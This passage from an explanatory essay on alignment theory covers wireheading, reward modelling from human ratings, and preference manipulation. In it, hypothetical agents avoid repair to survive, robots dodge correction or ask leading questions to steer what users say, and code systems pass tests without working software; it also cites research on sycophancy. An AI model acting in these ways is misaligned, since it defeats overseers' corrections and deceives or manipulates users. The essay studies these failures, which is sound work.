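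They also considered agents whose own code the environment can change. Once the box gives the maximum reward at every step, the only remaining threat to the agent's reward is a change to its code. In the special case they analyse, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A wireheading machine might therefore stay active, since it would have a reason to stop people from repairing it.

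*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed the world-model agent as a remedy. This agent first infers a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. Hibbard used his own dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the house, so a delusion that hid their true condition would have been no use to him.

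The difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. She might describe a diamond in words and pictures and hope that something in the model matches. Everitt and colleagues point out that retraining the model can also break the match later. One version might store 90% confidence that the diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that reads the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour. Hibbard supported his proposal with two worked examples but did not prove that it works in general. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of the idea, adds that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems than wireheading, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol.

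According to *Value learning*, a page on LessWrong, Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that an agent trained to maximise reward may pursue rewards that diverge from what people value. He proposed the preference learner, an agent that maximises utility over a pool of possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given everything the agent has done and observed. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that such an agent has no reason to wirehead in the traditional sense, because the rule that turns its experience into beliefs about utility is an abstract part of its definition, not a physical mechanism it could adjust.

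### Correction and manipulation

A world-model agent with the wrong utility function may resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts with a faulty reward function favouring rocks over diamonds. If the robot passes its user, she corrects the function. The robot can also drive over two switches that change the function directly. An ordinary reward maximiser flips the switches so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects everything.

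The robot loses its incentive to tamper in this way if it judges future states by its current reward function. At time k it maximises Σ R_k(s_t) instead of Σ R_t(s_t), so switching later to a function that gives higher rewards would not increase the total it is maximising. But a robot that foresees how a new function would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and gather rocks. Hibbard proved that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their own utility functions, so they would keep a bad function as well as a good one.

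Everitt and colleagues describe two robot designs that avoid this problem. One robot plans as though it would always follow its current function. It neither seeks nor avoids correction. In the example, it passes the user, accepts the new function and gathers diamonds. The other, a preference learner, goes to the user as soon as possible because it needs the information she has.

However, a preference learner can have a motive to influence what it learns, as Armstrong (2015) recognised in *Motivated Value Selection*. Suppose the rock is now so far away that delivering it after asking would score only 1, while delivering the diamond would still score 5. A neutral question is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If the robot's design treats whatever the owner answers as what she wants, a leading question that always gets the answer "the diamond" is worth 5, so the robot will ask it.

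The remedy is for the robot to treat her preference as a fact that the question cannot change. An answer she would give whatever her preference carries no information about it, so after the leading question the robot would still be only 80% sure. Delivering the diamond would then be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, and the neutral question would be better. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a learner of this kind tries to influence what its user tells it only to make the information more accurate. They add that it might do so by interrogating her forcefully. The designer must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to her preferences, as inverse reinforcement learning also requires. If that assumption is wrong, the robot may ignore genuine corrections.

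### Whether training produces a reward maximiser

Ring and Orseau's agent maximises reward by definition, but many AI systems receive reward only during training. An algorithm adjusts a neural network to make actions that earned a high reward more likely in similar situations. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained this way will probably not make reward their main goal.

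If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish, bins and how to grip things. If the robot later works out that the button changes its network, it has little reason to press the button itself. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button in future and less inclined to put rubbish away, which is what training has made it pursue. Turner thinks people mostly refuse to wirehead for a similar reason: someone who has learned to love her dog would not choose to become a person who neglects it.

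Turner also denies that reward expresses how good an outcome is. A trainer may give a robot points for moving towards the bin, even though nobody values the movement for its own sake. On this view, reward is more like a teaching schedule than a utility function.

Critics can cite theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the system explores more thoroughly than any real system does. If they applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one they had never tried. Critics can also object that training selects systems that earn a lot of reward, but it selects equally for anything that accompanies reward, such as a tidy room. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people don't make that their overriding aim.

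These replies show that reward need not become the system's goal, but they are less convincing about whether it will. If engineers train one system to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair software, a high score may be the only thing those tasks have in common, and Turner accepts that such variety could strengthen the system's thoughts about reward. He had not analysed systems that start as language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and graders. He also advises keeping the reward button out of reach until the system understands what pressing it would do, which is hard to arrange when the "button" is a flawed test that the system takes thousands of times during training.

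Turner could still be right even if a system pursues a score at the expense of its task. Suppose a system that writes software learns to pass its tests without making the program work. It may be choosing whatever it expects the grader to reward, or it may only have a habit of making tests pass, which flawed tests kept reinforcing. The user gets a broken program in both cases. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This suggests that a researcher could distinguish the two cases by telling the system that the tests no longer count and that a different grader will award the points. A system that pursues reward should switch to satisfying the new grader, which would count against Turner, whereas one with the habit should go on passing tests.

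### Fitting a reward model to ratings

For AI systems that answer questions, engineers often derive the reward from human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The engineers then train the original system to produce answers that score highly.

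The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the two-option case of the noisy rationality that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose 80 of 100 raters pick A. Engineers choose the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

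−80 ln P − 20 ln(1 − P).

If the two scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the total is 69.3. If A's score is higher by 3, P is 0.95 and the total is 64.9, because each of the 20 votes for B then has a probability of only about 0.05. The lowest total, 50.0, occurs where P is 0.8 and the gap is ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a third answer, C, to A, then C's score is higher than A's by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. C should therefore beat B with odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

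Only the gaps between scores affect the prediction, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore cannot show whether A is a good answer or just less bad than B. A gap of 1.39 also does not measure how much anyone cares about the difference. Suppose A and B both describe a medicine, but only B includes a warning that matters to one person in five. If 80 raters found A slightly easier to read and the other 20 badly needed the warning, A would still get the higher score.

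The formula can't separate strength of preference from reliability either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, in which a parameter β measures how consistently people choose the better option. The ratings determine only β times the difference in utility. A gap of 1.39 could mean a utility difference of 1.39 with β = 1, or of 0.139 with β = 10.

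The reward model learns to predict quick comparisons between answers. Raters may choose an answer without enjoying it, so the model's score doesn't measure pleasure. It doesn't measure considered preference either, because raters usually choose before anyone has acted on the advice. Training on ratings also differs from the preference learner's objective if the reward model returns a single score with no indication of uncertainty, because the system can't tell from that score when it should ask.

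*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility, explicitly or implicitly. Papers that reported their number of raters usually had fewer than 100. The figures are approximate because the annotators had to interpret each paper. They agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper maximised utility, but only 75% of the time about whether it defined values, which was not far above chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a partial explanation: in practice, engineers study these methods to improve performance on specific skills and do not check how closely the result matches particular values.

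### Ratings, later judgement and well-being

Suppose the woman with the sealed letter asks an AI system whether some scanned police files show that her father was an informer, and they do. An answer that casts doubt on the files might comfort her and earn the highest rating that evening, and a system that maximised her pleasure over the next ten years might also give it. A system that served her considered preference would tell her the truth.

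Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that what people say they want from AI systems often differs from what they reward. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but when they rate answers they tend to favour agreement over correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or status. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that systems trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. Paying dedicated raters doesn't remove the problem, because raters who lack expertise judge legal or medical answers by their fluency, confidence and length.

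*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what happens after a conversation with an AI ends. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI use raised productivity at first, but the specialists' expertise gradually declined. Other research found that flattering answers about a personal conflict made people less willing to accept responsibility and repair the relationship. In both cases, users could easily have given the AI a high rating at the time. AI companions reduced chronic loneliness and improved well-being for people who already had moderate social networks, but they carry a risk of emotional dependence.

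This evidence concerns the effects of using AI, and Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on ratings is the only cause. A specialist could lose skills by relying on even a perfectly honest system. Researchers could test ratings directly by recording a user's score for an answer, tracking her well-being afterwards, and asking her to judge the answer again once she had acted on it. Her later judgement would be closer to a considered preference and the well-being record closer to the hedonic account, so researchers could also see where the two differ.

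Replacing ratings with later outcomes creates a different problem. Suppose 70% of patients complete a treatment after hearing an honest account of its benefits and 80% complete it after hearing an exaggerated one. A system that maximises completion will exaggerate, even with a 5-point deduction for dishonesty, because 75 is still more than 70. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint, which rules out the exaggerated account however well it works. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), which compares reinforcement learners with hedonistic act utilitarians, likewise suggests that limiting what a system may do could be simpler than finding a better quantity for it to maximise.

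### Alternatives to maximising preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better data about preferences would not be enough. They object to four assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must do so, that a system serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and that a system serving many should satisfy their combined preferences.

They dispute the assumption about behaviour, arguing that preferences come from reasons and values and are not basic. Suppose a man chooses a nursing home for his mother because its staff treat residents with dignity. A record of his preference leaves out this reason, so a machine working from the record could not tell that he would change his mind if the staff changed. A reward that depends only on the present situation also has trouble representing preferences about order, such as a wish to visit one's mother before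 leaving on holiday. People may also have values they can't rank against each other, as when a student finds music and medicine incomparable.

Some of this can be addressed with richer mathematics while keeping preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores or a range of scores, using formal languages that can express the order of events, and modelling concepts such as dignity directly. A defender of considered preferences could accept all three proposals, since an idealised preference is supposed to reflect a person's reasons.

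Their more radical proposal is that a system should aim to follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A pupil who is stuck on a problem may prefer to be given the answer, but a good tutor gives a hint. The norm explains why the tutor should hold back, with no need to calculate the pupil's lifetime utility. Different systems could follow different norms, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into one function for a single powerful machine.

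Kazeev and Phan also object to maximising preferences, but they distrust the negotiation because people who accept bribery or deception may agree on norms that permit it. They would instead make competence the objective and require every system to be accurate, honest and lawful, leaving room for disagreement within those limits. Someone would still have to decide what those limits mean when, for example, the law requires a system to withhold information.

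*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes human flourishing as an aim alongside safety. Its account of flourishing resembles an objective list, since it includes health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships. That account would count the specialists' lost expertise and the damaged friendships that a rating misses. It would also suit someone who doubts that Butlin's human reward function could secure those goods.

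The standard defence of maximising preferences is that it protects people from paternalism. This argument applies Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy to machines. A system that maximises flourishing might decide that the woman is better off without the truth about her father, or that a contented recluse needs friends. If the system maximises what the woman wants, she can at least overrule it.

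Laukkonen and colleagues take the worry seriously and would let users decide which aims a system pursues. A user could choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that holds her to her long-term goals. The system may discourage Jack from smoking if he asks it to, but it may not adopt that goal on its own initiative. This answers much of the objection by making considered preferences decisive. The goods on the list then guide the system only when the user has authorised them or left a gap in her instructions.

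Role-based norms depend on preferences in a similar way. Pupils and parents can accept or reject a tutor's norms partly because they know what they want from a tutor. But agreement among several parties can bind each party to norms they would not have chosen alone, which protects people a user might otherwise harm. A system that satisfied only one user's preferences would help her cheat her neighbour if she wanted to. Satisfying her preferences guards against paternalism towards her, but it protects the neighbour only if the system counts the neighbour's preferences too.

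### Systems that change what people want

When a system's reward comes from people's reactions, those people are in effect its sensor, and it can gain reward by changing their preferences, much as it could by taping pictures over a camera. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". They would count this as tampering with reward if the intended task is to provide useful content.

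Suppose a woman enjoys documentaries, and a video service that shows them satisfies her on 7 evenings out of 10. If it showed her short clips instead, she would be satisfied on only 4 evenings out of 10 for the first month, but after that she would want clips and be satisfied on 9. Over twelve months of 30 evenings, the documentaries give 0.7 × 360 = 252 satisfied evenings, and the clips give 0.4 × 30 + 0.9 × 330 = 309. A service that maximises satisfied preferences will therefore show her clips and change what she wants, as the device that rewrites preferences would, but more slowly.

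If the service judged the whole year by her original preferences, the clips would score only 0.4 × 360 = 144, so it would leave her taste alone. This is the same rule as having the robot judge the future by its present reward function, and it has the same drawback. A service that applied the rule strictly could never help her appreciate opera, even if she had signed up for that. Considered preferences work better in this case because they can include a wish to acquire new tastes.

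A designer could adapt another method that Everitt and colleagues discuss, which uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The video service would estimate what the woman would have wanted after a year of some neutral selection, and serve that. But Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that any neutral selection exists. They argue that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, so every way of ordering the videos encourages some tastes and discourages others. Even asking her what she wants can affect her answer. In a well-known experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described the outcomes as survival rates instead of death rates, although the probabilities were identical.

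Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how a system influences preferences over time instead of treating them as a fixed target. Changes in what a person wants should be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, leave her more capable of acting under uncertainty and stay within limits on manipulation. She should also endorse them on reflection. Endorsement alone would be a weak test, because a system that can give her a taste for clips may also be able to make her approve of it, as the forced electrode creates gratitude.

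The test is stronger if the service describes the change to her beforehand, explains afterwards how it came about and makes it easy to go back. If she had asked for help with opera, the change would probably pass at every stage. If the service had replaced her documentaries with clips to raise its numbers, she might still be glad afterwards, but she would have had no chance to refuse. A designer who uses this test has to give her earlier judgement some authority over her later satisfaction, and can't work out how much from her ratings or her pleasure.
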